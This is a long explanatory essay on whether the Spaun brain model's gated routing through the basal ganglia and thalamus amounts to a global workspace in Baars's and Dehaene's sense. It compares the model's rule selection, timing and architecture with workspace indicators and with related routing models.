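# Does Spaun's gated routing amount to a global workspace?

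## Spaun, the global workspace, and what the comparison tests

Spaun, short for Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network, is a simulated brain of 2.5 million spiking neurons that Chris Eliasmith and six colleagues at the University of Waterloo published in 2012. It receives pictures of digits and other characters and responds by drawing with a simulated arm. It can perform eight tasks because a model of the basal ganglia and thalamus, structures deep in the brain, controls which parts of the simulated cortex pass information to which others. Global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for a small shared store, which makes it available to all of these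 processes at once.

In broad outline, Spaun resembles a global workspace. It has specialised parts and a competition that one option wins at a time, and the win has effects across the simulated cortex. Limited searches found no published study that compares the two part by part, so judgements about the resemblance are inferences from Spaun's published design unless a source states them.

### What Spaun does

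By 2012, other groups had reported brain simulations with 1 billion and even 100 billion neurons, far more than Spaun has. In *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, Eliasmith and colleagues (2012) objected that none of these simulations connected neural activity to a variety of specific behaviours. Spaun was their attempt to do that.

Spaun's only input is a stream of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten or typed characters, and its only output is the movement of a simulated arm with mass, length and inertia. Each image lasts 150 milliseconds and is followed by a blank of the same length. The letter A followed by a digit from 0 to 7 sets the task. In the simplest two tasks, Spaun copies a handwritten digit in its original style, or recognises it and writes it in a default hand. In others it learns by trial which of three options brings the most reward, repeats a list, counts on from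 a starting number, or reports which digit is at a given position in a list or where a given digit appears. The last two tasks are closer to reasoning. In one, Spaun sees a few examples such as 0 0 7 4 → 7 4 and must apply the same pattern to a new string. In the other, it must complete series such as 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ?, which have the same form as the items in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test.

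Spaun does these tasks fairly well. It recognised 94% of handwritten digits it had not been trained on, compared with about 98% for people. On the Raven-like task, it scored 88% after an adjustment to make the figure comparable with human scores. People average 89% on the five of the original 36 matrices that need only the kind of induction this task tests. When Spaun repeats a list, it makes more errors in the middle than at either end, as people do.

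How Spaun performs its tasks matters more for the comparison with a workspace than its scores do. It performs all eight tasks in any order with the same circuitry, without adjustment between tasks. Eliasmith and colleagues describe the problem it solves as coordination. The model has a visual hierarchy that compresses images, a motor hierarchy that expands a short command into joint movements, and a working memory. It also has five subsystems: one turns visual patterns into concepts, one extracts relations between items, one evaluates reward, one unpacks items from memory, and one turns concepts into motor commands and times them. An action-selection mechanism, which models the basal ganglia, changes which of these components sends information to which.

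Spaun's developers acknowledge that it cannot learn a wholly new task, that its concepts hardly extend beyond the digits 0 to 9, and that it lacks many brain areas. Its attention and eye position are also fixed, so it cannot control its own input. Eliasmith (2023), in *How to build a brain*, presented a second version as the world's largest functional brain model, but the question here is about the 2012 model.

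### Vectors in neurons, and semantic pointers

Everything that moves between Spaun's parts is a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers. Two numbers can give a position on a sheet of paper; a few hundred can stand for something much richer. A group of neurons represents a vector by dividing up the work. Each neuron has a preferred direction and fires fastest when the vector points that way. In symbols, the current flowing into a neuron is

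J = α(e · x) + J_bias

where x is the vector, e the neuron's preferred direction, α its gain (how strongly it responds) and J_bias a constant background current. The product e · x is large when the two directions agree. The current charges the simulated cell until it fires a spike, after which the charging starts again.

Reading the vector back out is simpler. Each neuron has a fixed set of weights, and the sum of every neuron's activity multiplied by its weights is an estimate of x. Larger groups give better estimates, and losing a few neurons does little harm because no single neuron carries the value. The connections from one group to the next can also be set so that the second group represents some function of what the first represents, which is how a network of neurons computes. For most of Spaun, the modellers calculated these connection weights in advance. The weights change while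 the model runs only in the reward-learning task.

A semantic pointer is a vector of this kind produced by compression. The visual hierarchy compresses 784 pixel values into a much shorter vector that keeps the features useful for telling digits apart. The name comes from computing, where a pointer is a short address that leads to a larger body of data. Unlike an ordinary address, a semantic pointer resembles what it points to, so similar images give similar vectors.

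In the list-repeating task, Spaun's visual hierarchy compresses an image of a digit, such as a 2, into a visual pointer. An associative memory then maps this pointer to a conceptual one, which can be written TWO, as the documentation of the simulation software Nengo explains. If the digit came third in the list, the model binds TWO to a pointer for third position, P3, using the mathematical operation convolution, written ⊗. The result, TWO ⊗ P3, is also a vector, and the model adds it to whatever is already in working memory, so it stores the whole list as one sum. When a question mark appears, the basal ganglia reroute the connections, and the model unpacks the items one position at a time, maps each to a motor command and draws it. The published figures label the neural activity with words such as "TWO" to help readers, but the simulation doesn't use these labels.

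Spaun is one instance of a general design, the Semantic Pointer Architecture. *Semantic Pointer Architecture*, the University of Waterloo laboratory's own overview, classes the routing of information throughout the brain as control and gives the basal ganglia a central role in it. If Spaun has a workspace, it most likely lies in that routing or in something the routing produces.

### Baars's theory and its neuronal version

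Baars wanted to explain why a person can be conscious of very little at any moment, yet seems able to use it for almost anything, including speech, memory and action. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsøy, 2013) puts the limit at one to four unrelated items. Baars proposed that consciousness is limited because its contents are so widely available.

He explained the idea with a theatre metaphor. *Neuronal mechanisms of consciousness* describes a bright spot on the stage of working memory, and only what is in that spot is conscious. Contexts backstage shape what appears in the light without appearing themselves. The audience in the dark consists of specialised systems, from long-term memories to motor habits, which all receive what happens in the bright spot.

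Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, divide the workspace's function into uptake, broadcast and processing. Uptake is the competition for entry. Their example is binocular rivalry, in which a viewer shown a different picture in each eye sees the two alternate instead of blending. Broadcast sends the winner back to a wide range of modules, the specialised systems that supplied the candidates. Baars added that a content needs positive feedback from the modules that receive it, as well as high activation, to stay in the workspace. Processing is what the workspace does with a content while holding it, such as combining the meanings of two words into one idea.

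The broadcast goes out widely because it isn't known in advance which modules will use it. Baars and colleagues compare it to a fire alarm, which has to reach everyone because the right responders aren't known beforehand. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini draw a contrast that is important for Spaun, between this arrangement and a pairwise architecture, in which modules send information directly to one another and never pool it.

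Spaun's wiring diagram has no box marked "workspace", but on Baars's later view this does little to show that Spaun lacks one. Baars and colleagues argue that the brain's workspace is a functional hub with no single anatomical location. Any region of the cortex and thalamus can win the competition and become, for 100 to 200 milliseconds, the source of a broadcast to many others. A workspace in Spaun could likewise be something its parts do together.

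Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their co-workers developed the theory into a claim about neurons, called the global neuronal workspace. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020) describes this workspace as a network of neurons with long-range connections, dense in the prefrontal, parieto-temporal and cingulate regions of the cortex. A weak or irrelevant stimulus can travel forward through the visual system, and may even influence behaviour, while remaining unconscious. A strong or relevant one sets off ignition, an all-or-none activation of a broad network of areas. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2020 definition by Mashour and colleagues on which ignition is also exclusive, meaning that some workspace neurons code the current content while the rest are inhibited. After ignition, excitation passes back and forth between distant areas, a process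 called reverberation, which keeps the activity going after the stimulus has gone.

In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel calls global workspace theory a family of theories that differ in detail. A system can therefore satisfy one version but not another, and Spaun, a functional design built from simulated neurons, may well do so.

### Access and felt experience

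The word "conscious" needs the same care. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguished two senses that he thought other writers often confused. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational guidance of speech and action. It is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee.

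A workspace bears most directly on access, since making information available to many modules is close to what access means. Some of the theory's defenders also apply it to experience. In a 2001 passage quoted in Closer to Truth's *Baars's and Dehaene's Global Workspace Theory*, Dehaene and Naccache proposed that global availability is what we experience as a conscious state. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also read the theory as covering both senses.

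Critics deny that access to information is enough to establish felt experience without further argument. Some draw on recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes how this theory and global workspace theory might each explain a different part of consciousness. Broadcast would account for access, while local feedback loops would be necessary and sufficient for felt experience. Biological naturalists, whose view the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* contrasts with functionalism, object that consciousness needs a living substrate, which no simulation has, however well it is organised. The distinction between access and felt experience is also disputed. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) suggest reframing it as a way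 to unify the sensory and cognitive theories, both of which they think the data support.

Comparing Spaun with a workspace doesn't require resolving any of these questions, but they limit what the comparison could show. If Spaun had a complete workspace, that would be evidence that its contents are access-conscious in a thin sense, meaning that they are available for the few kinds of inference and drawing that Spaun can do. It would be evidence of felt experience only for someone who already accepted that such experience comes with access. A negative result would also be limited, because a recurrent processing theorist would not think that the lack of a workspace settles whether Spaun feels anything.

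### Two yardsticks

The functional yardstick comes from Butlin, Long and colleagues, a group of philosophers and scientists who assess artificial systems by asking what follows from existing theories of consciousness. As *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) presents the method, each theory yields indicators, and finding them in a system should shift one's confidence that it is conscious. They are not meant as a proof. Global workspace theory yields four, each more demanding than the last:

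1. The system has several specialised parts, or modules, that can operate in parallel.
2. It has a workspace of limited capacity. This makes a bottleneck in the flow of information, so the system also needs selective attention to determine what gets through.
3. Whatever is in the workspace is available to all the modules. This is global broadcast, and it includes the modules that handle input, so information has to flow back towards the senses as well as onward to action.
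4. Attention depends on the state of the system as well as on new input, and the system can therefore use the workspace to query one module after another in the course of a complex task.

Many designs fail the third indicator. A chain that runs from several inputs through a narrow middle to an output can satisfy the first two without ever sending anything back. The fourth makes a workspace useful for extended thought. For example, someone looking for lost keys recalls where they last had them, pictures the room, goes to look, and uses what they find to decide what to try to remember next.

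None of the four includes a threshold or activity that outlasts its cause. The neuronal standard adds these as ignition and reverberation. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) offers some precedent for keeping the two standards separate, since it uses different measures for how sharply the workspace's activation jumps and how far information spreads through the system.

A machine can meet the functional yardstick and still fail the neuronal one. Suppose that ten modules share a single register. Every tenth of a second, a selector picks the best candidate, taking the current goal into account, and copies it into the register, where all ten modules can read and use it. The strength of the copy rises smoothly with the strength of the original, and the register is wiped when its source falls silent. With suitable modules, this machine can satisfy all four indicators. But it never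 ignites, because a slightly stronger input gives only a slightly stronger copy, and nothing in it reverberates. Theorists would disagree about whether it has a global workspace. The neuronal yardstick seems fair for Spaun, because Spaun consists of simulated neurons with realistic time constants and its makers present it as comparable with neural data. The absence of ignition is therefore harder to excuse in Spaun than in a scheduling program.

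### Two readings of the loop

In Spaun, the basal ganglia select an action based on the state of the cortex. That action changes what flows through the cortex, which produces a new state from which the basal ganglia select the next action.

On one reading, Spaun's gated routing is a global workspace. Candidate contents in different parts of the cortex compete, the basal ganglia select a winner, and the winner gains influence over what the rest of the system does. No single part of Spaun holds the winner, but that would not matter, because Baars's functional hub has no fixed location either.

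On the other reading, the loop is a serial controller. It sends contents from a particular sender to a particular receiver, one transfer after another, in an order it determines, and never makes them available to every part at once. Spaun would then be a pairwise architecture with a very good controller. It could still solve the coordination problem that Eliasmith and colleagues set themselves, and much of the flexible behaviour that people credit to a workspace might need only good routing.

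The readings disagree about whether the competition selects a content or an instruction about where to send one, and about how many parts can use a content after the selection. They agree that Spaun meets the first indicator, which requires specialised systems that can work in parallel but does not require them to be isolated from one another. Spaun's hierarchies and subsystems have distinct functions, and all of its neurons run at the same time; the visual hierarchy compresses the next image while working memory holds the digits already shown. Spaun meets the condition only modestly, because it has one sense and a vocabulary of little more than ten digits, and in the list task its parts work mostly as successive stages of one process, with few rival sources of content. Meeting the condition also does not favour the workspace reading, because a routing system needs specialised parts as much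 as a global workspace does.

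## How Spaun's basal ganglia and thalamus route information

Specialised parts are of little use unless the right ones connect at the right time. *Biological cognition*, a draft book chapter on the Semantic Pointer Architecture, gives the example of a phone call in which visual information has to drive a person's speech when a friend asks what they can see, but information about smell has to drive it when the friend asks what they can smell. The chapter divides the problem into choosing what to do and then changing the flow of information to match. Spaun's basal ganglia make the choice, and its thalamus carries the result back to the cortex.

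On each pass round the loop, connections from the cortex to the basal ganglia measure how well cortical activity matches each rule's condition. The basal ganglia select the rule that matches best and stop inhibiting the thalamic cells for that rule. Those cells then either send a fixed pattern to the cortex or open a connection between two subsystems.

### Comparing the cortex with every rule

According to *Spaun* (Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, 2012), a rule's condition specifies one or more cortical areas and the vector each should hold. Its action can place a given vector in one area, connect one area to another, or do both.

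The measure of a match is the dot product: multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. If both vectors have length 1, identical ones score 1, and unrelated ones with hundreds of entries usually score close to 0. For a simple rule, the utility is

u_i = m_i · w

where w is the vector that the cortex currently represents and m_i is the vector in the condition of rule i. The draft chapter stacks these conditions as the rows of a matrix M, so that a single multiplication, Mw, yields every utility at once. Spaun has no separate place where this sum happens. The modellers built M into the strengths of the synapses between the cortex and the basal ganglia, so the arriving spikes already carry the utilities.

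A utility of this kind measures similarity. It includes an estimate of how well the action will turn out only in the reward-learning task, where an unexpected reward triggers a dopamine signal that changes connections in the basal ganglia, and so changes which option wins next time. Eliasmith and colleagues ran this task for 60 trials. Each of the three options in turn was the best for 20 trials, rewarded 72% of the time while the other two were rewarded 12% of the time, and Spaun's choices shifted as the best option changed.

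Adding a rule to Spaun takes far fewer neurons than adding another component for rules to connect. The draft chapter estimates that each new rule needs about 100 extra neurons. Eliasmith and colleagues report that the Raven-like reasoning task added only 900 neurons, all in the basal ganglia and thalamus, whereas another working memory network would need about 200,000. Much of the difference between Spaun's tasks therefore lies in a few rules about components that the tasks share.

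### Picking one rule

The selection circuit follows a model that Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave published in 2001. Their model had one idealised unit per rule in each area of the basal ganglia, with a number representing its firing rate. In *Dynamic Behaviour of a Spiking Model of Action Selection in the Basal Ganglia* (2010), Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith replaced each unit with 20 spiking neurons.

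Each rule in Spaun's basal ganglia has its own group of output cells, which normally fire and inhibit the thalamus. The basal ganglia select a rule by silencing its group while the other groups keep firing.

Two opposing signals produce this result. Cortical input enters the basal ganglia through the striatum and the subthalamic nucleus. The striatum inhibits only the output cells of the matching rule, while the subthalamic nucleus excites the output cells of every rule. This arrangement fits the anatomy, since real striatal connections are fairly local and subthalamic ones very broad. It also fits the fact that a real neuron typically either excites or inhibits its targets, not both.

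Suppose that three rules have utilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 at some moment in a list task. They can be called "store", "recall" and "new task". In the simplest version of the circuit, the subthalamic nucleus adds up the three utilities and sends half the total, 0.8, to every group of output cells. The striatum then subtracts each rule's own utility:

- store: 0.8 − 0.8 = 0
- recall: 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3
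- new task: 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

Only the store rule's output cells are silent, so store wins. The arithmetic works because Stewart and colleagues chose convenient utilities, as they acknowledge in the draft chapter. If the utilities were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the shared excitation would be 1.2. Even the output cells for the rule with the highest utility would then have an activity of 0.3, so no rule would win.

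Gurney and colleagues dealt with this by adding the external globus pallidus, another part of the basal ganglia. It receives similar signals and feeds back to the subthalamic nucleus and the output cells, which adjusts the shared excitation to the overall level of the utilities. Nengo's published code for this network includes the weights of the full circuit. The table gives the steady values those weights produce for the three rules, without the scatter that spiking neurons would add.

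| Stage | Store | Recall | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Striatal inhibition of the rule's own output cells | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Activity of the output cells | 0 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Signal reaching the thalamus | 0 | −0.78 | −1.35 |
| Activity of the thalamic cells | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on the cortex | action takes place | none | none |

The thalamus helps with the last step of the selection. Each of its groups receives a constant drive of 1, and the groups inhibit one another. Without this mutual inhibition, the recall rule's thalamic cells would stay active at about 0.2, and a connection that should be shut would let some signal through.

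The full circuit also selects only the best rule when the utilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. By the same calculation, that rule's output falls below 0.1, and its thalamic cells settle at about 0.8 while the cells for the other two rules go to zero. The best rule's release is weaker than in the first example.

### What the winning rule does

The simplest action sends a fixed vector to the cortex. The draft chapter demonstrates this with a model that recites the alphabet using 25 rules, such as "if working memory holds A, set it to B". Once the modeller puts A into working memory, the first rule wins and replaces it with B, which makes the second rule win, and so on to Z. The connections from cortex to basal ganglia contain the vector that each rule tests, and the connections from thalamus to cortex contain the vector that it sends.

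This model fails when a permanent connection feeds visual input into working memory. The recital jumps to whatever letter is in view and stays there as long as the image does. The model needs a way to block visual input for most of the sequence and let it in at one chosen point.

A gate multiplies the signal passing along a connection by a number, which is zero when the connection is shut and nonzero when it is open. The draft chapter takes this mechanism from a model of visual attention in which control neurons determine which signals travel up the visual hierarchy. In the repaired alphabet model, only the rule that fires at Z opens the connection from vision to working memory.

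Gating also allows more general rules. "If vision contains a letter, copy it to working memory" covers all 26 letters, because the action doesn't specify the vector that it moves. The selection circuit picks the rule, which then sends whatever the source area holds. The difference between selecting a rule and selecting content matters for whether Spaun has the kind of competition that workspace theory requires.

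A gated connection can transform the content it carries. One small model in Nengo's collection has two competing rules. If the visual input contains the vector STATEMENT, the first rule copies that input to memory. If it contains QUESTION, the second rule combines the memory with an approximate inverse of the question and sends the result to the motor area. After a statement that binds RED to CIRCLE, a question about RED yields a vector close to CIRCLE. Spaun's question-answering task uses the same method, with the winning rule sending working memory the vector needed to extract the answer.

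### How long a cycle takes

Stewart and colleagues timed the loop by connecting their 2010 basal ganglia model to a thalamus and a cortical area of 5,000 neurons, then giving the combined model rules that ran in a chain from A to B to C. With realistic settings for the inhibitory synapses, going from one simple action to the next took 34 to 44 milliseconds. When the action had to route a value between cortical areas, a cycle took 59 to 73 milliseconds.

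Selection takes only part of that time, about 14 milliseconds when one rule is far ahead and about 38 when the top two are almost level. The shorter time agrees with recordings from rats, in which output cells of the basal ganglia fell silent 14 to 17 milliseconds after a comparable input. Stewart and colleagues presented the slower selection for near-ties as a new prediction.

Models of human cognition usually assume 50 milliseconds per step, a figure fitted to behavioural data. The draft chapter suggests that this is an average over simple and routing actions, whose times would fall on either side of it. That is plausible, but it explains a figure that was already well known. Stronger support for the model comes from the fact that Stewart and colleagues took its time constants from physiology and had no free parameter with which to tune the result.

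The time constant of a synapse says how quickly its effect fades after a spike; after one time constant, a little over a third is left. Spaun uses these values:

- 50 milliseconds for the NMDA receptors on recurrent connections, where a group of neurons feeds back to itself
- 10 milliseconds for the AMPA receptors on most other excitatory connections
- 8 milliseconds for the inhibitory GABA receptors in the basal ganglia

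Dopamine connections also have a constant of 10 milliseconds. Eliasmith and colleagues say that these few constants and the architecture largely determine the whole model's timing.

The 2010 cycle times may not apply exactly to Spaun, because Stewart and colleagues measured them with 2-millisecond excitatory synapses, and Spaun's slower ones could lengthen the loop. Spaun's counting speed offers a loose check. When Spaun adds by counting silently, each count takes about 419 milliseconds, compared with 344 (give or take 135) in people. That is long enough for about six routing cycles at the 2010 speeds, which seems reasonable for a step that updates two running totals and tests whether to stop.

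### A list, from cue to written answer

Stewart and colleagues (2012) show a version of Spaun, with 2.3 million neurons and six tasks, repeating the list 4, 3, 2, 6. The input is A 3 [ 4 3 2 6 ] ?, one symbol every 300 milliseconds, so the question mark appears 2.4 seconds after the start. They give the rules for recognising a single digit and say that the list task builds on them, with a closing bracket to mark the end of the list. Three gates matter here. The task gate runs from vision to the part of working memory that records the current task, the storage gate runs from the information encoding subsystem to general working memory, and the recall gate runs from general working memory towards the motor system.

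The letter A matches a rule that sends a fixed vector, the one for "?", to the task area. Here the vector means that a task is about to begin. While it is in the task area, it matches another rule, which opens the task gate. When the 3 appears, it passes through this gate and replaces the "?". The condition that opened the gate no longer holds, so the gate should close.

The storage gate is shut at this point, so the 3 doesn't enter the list. About a second later, another 3 arrives as the second item of the list, which goes into general working memory without changing the task area. The visual hierarchy processes the two digits alike, but the first works as an instruction and the second as an item to remember because different gates are open when they arrive.

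The opening bracket matches the rule that opens the storage gate. The concept for each digit then passes from information encoding into working memory, which binds it to the digit's position. Spaun computes each position by convolving the previous one with a fixed vector, so it doesn't need a stored table of positions.

The storage gate has to stay open after the opening bracket disappears so that the first digit can be stored. The rule that controls it therefore can't test only the current image. Spaun's working memory includes components that keep a stable record of intermediate task states, and the storage gate presumably depends on one of them. Eliasmith and colleagues describe this phase slightly differently, saying that the task cue itself switches the network into a storage state. The closing bracket ends the list, so it should also shut the storage gate, although the published summary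 of the rules doesn't include this step.

During recall, the question mark and the 3 in the task area together match a rule that opens the recall gate. The list then passes from working memory to the information decoding subsystem, which extracts the items in order. If the task area held a 1, the same question mark would instead send a single remembered digit to the motor system. Motor processing holds back each new command until the arm has finished the current one, and Spaun writes 4 3 2 6.

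When Spaun has lost an item from a list, it writes a dash in its place and continues. In one published example, it answers 4 2 5 3 4 2 with 4 2 5 – 4 2. When Eliasmith and colleagues showed Spaun four task cues in a row before any list, it correctly performed the last task. This supports the description of the task gate, in which each new cue overwrites the one before.

### One winner, and what runs without it

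The published descriptions suggest that Spaun selects one rule at a time for the whole model. Eliasmith and colleagues' diagram shows a single action-selection mechanism, and Stewart and colleagues (2012) write that its output cells inhibit every rule except the current best match. In Nengo's code, the subthalamic nucleus of a selection network excites the output cells of all the rules in that network, so each rule competes with all the others. Nothing in the accounts of the 2012 model suggests that Spaun has separate competitions for vision, memory and movement, although a modeller could run two such networks side by side.

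One winning rule can still do several things. The general form of a rule lets it send a vector to one area while it connects two others, and the path from memory to the arm runs through several subsystems. More than one piece of information can therefore move at a time, but two unrelated changes of routing have to happen one after the other unless the modellers wrote a rule that makes both.

Much of Spaun's traffic never passes through a gate. In their diagram of the architecture, Eliasmith and colleagues mark the subsystems whose incoming information the action-selection mechanism can control, and the marking doesn't apply to every box. The rules themselves suggest where the ungated connections lie:

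- The visual hierarchy compresses each image whatever the task, and its result reaches the basal ganglia without any rule's permission. If it didn't, a new letter A could not interrupt what Spaun was doing.
- The connections that carry the rest of the cortical state to the basal ganglia must also stay open, because the selection depends on them.
- Working memory feeds back to itself continuously. If that feedback depended on the winning rule, Spaun would begin to lose its list whenever a different rule won.
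- Once a command has reached the motor hierarchy, expanding it into joint movements needs no further selection.

These are inferences from what the model must do to perform its tasks, except for the feedback in working memory, which the modellers describe directly. They imply that the gates control a limited set of transfers between subsystems that are all active anyway. When a rule loses, the content it would have moved stays where it is and can still affect the next competition.

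### What Spaun 2.0 changed

In the doctoral thesis *Spaun 2.0*, Choo (2018) reorganised and rebuilt the model. The final version has about 6.6 million neurons and performs 12 tasks. It is more accurate than the original on the list task and on the two tasks that require working out a pattern. Its arm can adapt to unfamiliar forces, and its visual system handles colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. In his 2023 talk, Eliasmith gave a figure of 6.3 million neurons and said the overall architecture had changed little from the first version.

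The important addition for control is the ability to follow general instructions. Choo and Eliasmith (2013) had already developed this ability in *General Instruction Following in a Large-Scale Biologically Plausible Brain Model*, using a separate model of 318,870 neurons with its own cortical modules, basal ganglia and thalamus. The model can hold an instruction such as "if you see a 1, push button A, and if you see a 2, push button B". Neural activity represents the instruction, and fixed connections to the basal ganglia, thalamus and other areas detect when part of it applies and carry it out. The model took 77 milliseconds longer to choose between two buttons than to respond to a single signal, which Choo and Eliasmith report as consistent with human results.

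In the 2012 model, by contrast, the rules exist only as connection strengths. Spaun can change the order in which it applies them, and in the reward task it can learn to prefer one to another, but it can't get a new rule from an image. The instruction-following model also relies on wired-in rules, but they form a general procedure for reading and applying other rules. The draft chapter had described two ways this might work. A gate might temporarily load a remembered rule into the connections around the basal ganglia, or existing routing actions might interpret the instruction within the cortex, which the chapter described as more likely. Either way, the contents of memory can help determine what the system does next in a task its modellers never specified, whereas in the original Spaun they can do this only within its eight tasks.

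## What competes in Spaun: rules or contents

In Spaun, rules compete for control of the connections and the winning rule determines which content moves, whereas in a global workspace the contents themselves compete for entry. Both arrangements can lead to the same drawing from the same input. Their results differ when the same rule would win whatever the contents were.

### Two digits and one rule

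Suppose that Spaun holds TWO in memory 1 and SEVEN in memory 2. One rule connects memory 1 to the motor system when the cue FIRST is in view, and another connects memory 2 to the motor system when the cue SECOND is in view. These two rules are made up, but they have the same form as Spaun's own. With FIRST in view, their utilities are

- memory 1 rule: FIRST · FIRST = 1
- memory 2 rule: SECOND · FIRST ≈ 0

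The memory 1 rule wins, and Spaun draws a 2. If the digits swap places, the utilities stay the same and Spaun draws a 7. Doubling the strength of the activity that represents SEVEN doesn't change the utilities either. The digits don't affect which rule wins, because neither rule's condition tests the memories.

In a workspace, TWO and SEVEN would compete. A digit's chance of winning would depend on how strongly the system represented it and how relevant it was to the cue, and the loser would stay out of the workspace until it won a later round. In Spaun, SEVEN stays in its own memory, as active as before, and any subsystem with an open connection to that memory can still use it.

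A model of the basal ganglia can also select contents, so this difference doesn't come from using the basal ganglia as the selector. *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (Shanahan, 2006) describes a controller for a simulated robot in which patterns of activity in several cortical areas compete. The pattern selected by the basal ganglia model enters a workspace that sends it back out to many areas. The robot uses this loop to rehearse its actions. Before it turns right, for example, it simulates the view it would then have, and if it has learned to avoid red cylinders, the expected sight of one makes the turn less likely. The basal ganglia model therefore helps select both the simulated view and the movement.

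Spaun's architecture could support a competition between digits too. A modeller could write one rule for each digit in each memory, such as "if memory 1 holds TWO, send TWO to the motor system". Ten digits and two memories would need 20 rules, or about 2,000 neurons at the draft chapter's estimate of 100 per rule. The more strongly a memory represented its digit, the higher the matching rule's utility would be, so selecting a rule would amount to selecting a digit. The reward-learning task comes close to this, since the winning action determines which of three options Spaun chooses. But those options are possible responses, not competing contents held in different parts of the cortex.

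Most of Spaun's flexibility comes from general rules instead, which ignore the digits they move.

### Why selecting a rule might be enough

A defender of the workspace reading can reply that when a rule opens the path from memory 1, it selects whatever memory 1 holds. Human attention often works this way. Someone at a party can choose to listen to the person on their left without knowing what that person will say. If that counts as selecting a content, it seems unfair to exclude Spaun for selecting its contents by location.

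Contents also have some influence over which rule wins. For example, the letter A triggers the rule that prepares Spaun for a new task. In such cases, a content causes its own selection, or something close to it.

The best argument for the workspace reading is what Spaun does over many cycles. In the counting task, for example, the running totals determine whether Spaun takes another step or stops. Its routing depends on the current task and its results so far, and it queries its subsystems in turn, much as Butlin, Long and colleagues' fourth indicator requires.

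There is also a precedent for connecting rules with consciousness. ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human thought, also runs on condition–action rules. Its rules respond to the contents of small stores called buffers, and each module has one or more. Stocco, Lebiere and Anderson's 2010 paper *Conditional Routing of Information to the Cortex*, which presents a related model, says these buffers correspond to consciously available representations in the cortex. *Dynamically Partitionable Autoassociative Networks as a Solution to the Neural Binding Problem* goes further and calls all of ACT-R's slots together its "global workspace".

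That precedent helps Spaun less than it might seem to. If a content is conscious because rules can read it, then it is conscious before any rule wins. In a version of the example whose rules did test the memories, TWO and SEVEN would both qualify, and so would everything else that a condition could test. In Baars's theory, winning the competition is what gives a content its special status. ACT-R's buffers are more like a set of noticeboards that one clerk reads. (Thagard and Stewart's theory, which makes consciousness a matter of competition among semantic pointers, uses a different criterion again.)

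### A bottleneck on actions

The case against calling this a global workspace starts with the fact that selected contents go to different places. In the list task, the task gate leads to the task area, the storage gate to general working memory, and the recall gate towards the arm. Contents that win the competition do not all enter one place, and they have nothing in common except that a rule moved them.

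General working memory resembles the missing store in that it has a limited capacity, since Spaun loses items from lists, and contents enter it through a gate. However, digits don't compete to enter it, because Spaun stores every digit that appears while the gate is open. The competition in Spaun therefore doesn't decide what enters this limited store.

One rule can move two digits at once, so the limit on rules is also not a limit on contents. How many contents can move at a time depends on how the modellers divided the work into rules, whereas a workspace with room for one to four items has that limit no matter how its task is described.

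The defender could also reply by citing Shanahan, who compares the workspace to the infrastructure of a communications network and argues that it isn't a unit that stores or processes information. If he is right, Spaun doesn't need a common store, but it does need to make the selected content widely available. Selecting a rule might then count as the uptake stage of a workspace, as long as the content the rule releases reaches enough of the system.

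Spaun only partly meets the second indicator, which concerns capacity. It has a bottleneck and a form of selective attention, because its gates admit visual information at some times and not at others, depending on the task. But the bottleneck restricts actions, and the published design doesn't identify a limited workspace that the selected contents enter. Spaun comes closer to meeting the fourth indicator, because it queries its subsystems in succession and in a way that depends on its state, although only within tasks that its modellers built in. I think it still doesn't meet the fourth indicator as worded, which requires the system to make these queries through a workspace, but it has much of the function the indicator describes.

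### Three accounts of serial routing

Other models of routing differ on what makes thought serial, which is relevant to whether Spaun's one-rule limit is the right kind.

In Stocco and colleagues' 2010 model, the basal ganglia route information by pairing a source region of the cortex with a destination. Cortical areas constantly send signals to one another, but most are too weak to change what the receiving area represents. The basal ganglia strengthen certain signals. One group of neurons in the striatum selects the source. This alone would send the source's content to every area connected to it, so another group blocks the unwanted destinations.

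In one of their simulations, the model hears one of three tones and has to say "one", "two" or "three". The basal ganglia first route the tone from the auditory area to a prefrontal area, which retrieves the matching word, and then route the word to the vocal area. With practice, the striatum learns to reproduce signals it has transferred many times, and the model can skip some intermediate steps in the cortex.

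Stocco and colleagues' model can make two or three transfers at once, and two sources can feed one destination. ACT-R allows only one rule at a time. Stocco and colleagues say their model could adopt this restriction, but its workings don't require it. The bottleneck in their model is the striatal resources that current actions use, so a complex action can fill the available capacity, while several simple ones may run together. On this account, Spaun's single winner is a design choice that other routing systems need not share.

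Stocco and colleagues also simulated Huntington's disease, which mainly kills the striatal neurons that veto destinations in their model. When they disabled some of those neurons, degraded contents spread to areas that shouldn't have received them and were, in their words, "mistakenly broadcast". Sending one content to many places, which is the purpose of a workspace, is a fault in a router of this kind.

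*The Brain's Router* (Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues, 2010) located the bottleneck in the cortex. Dehaene, one of the main developers of the global neuronal workspace, co-wrote the paper. In its network of about 21,000 spiking neurons, "router" neurons link stimuli to responses, and a separate group of task-setting neurons determines which router neurons can build up enough activity to trigger a response. The task-setting neurons for different tasks inhibit one another, so only one task can use the router at a time.

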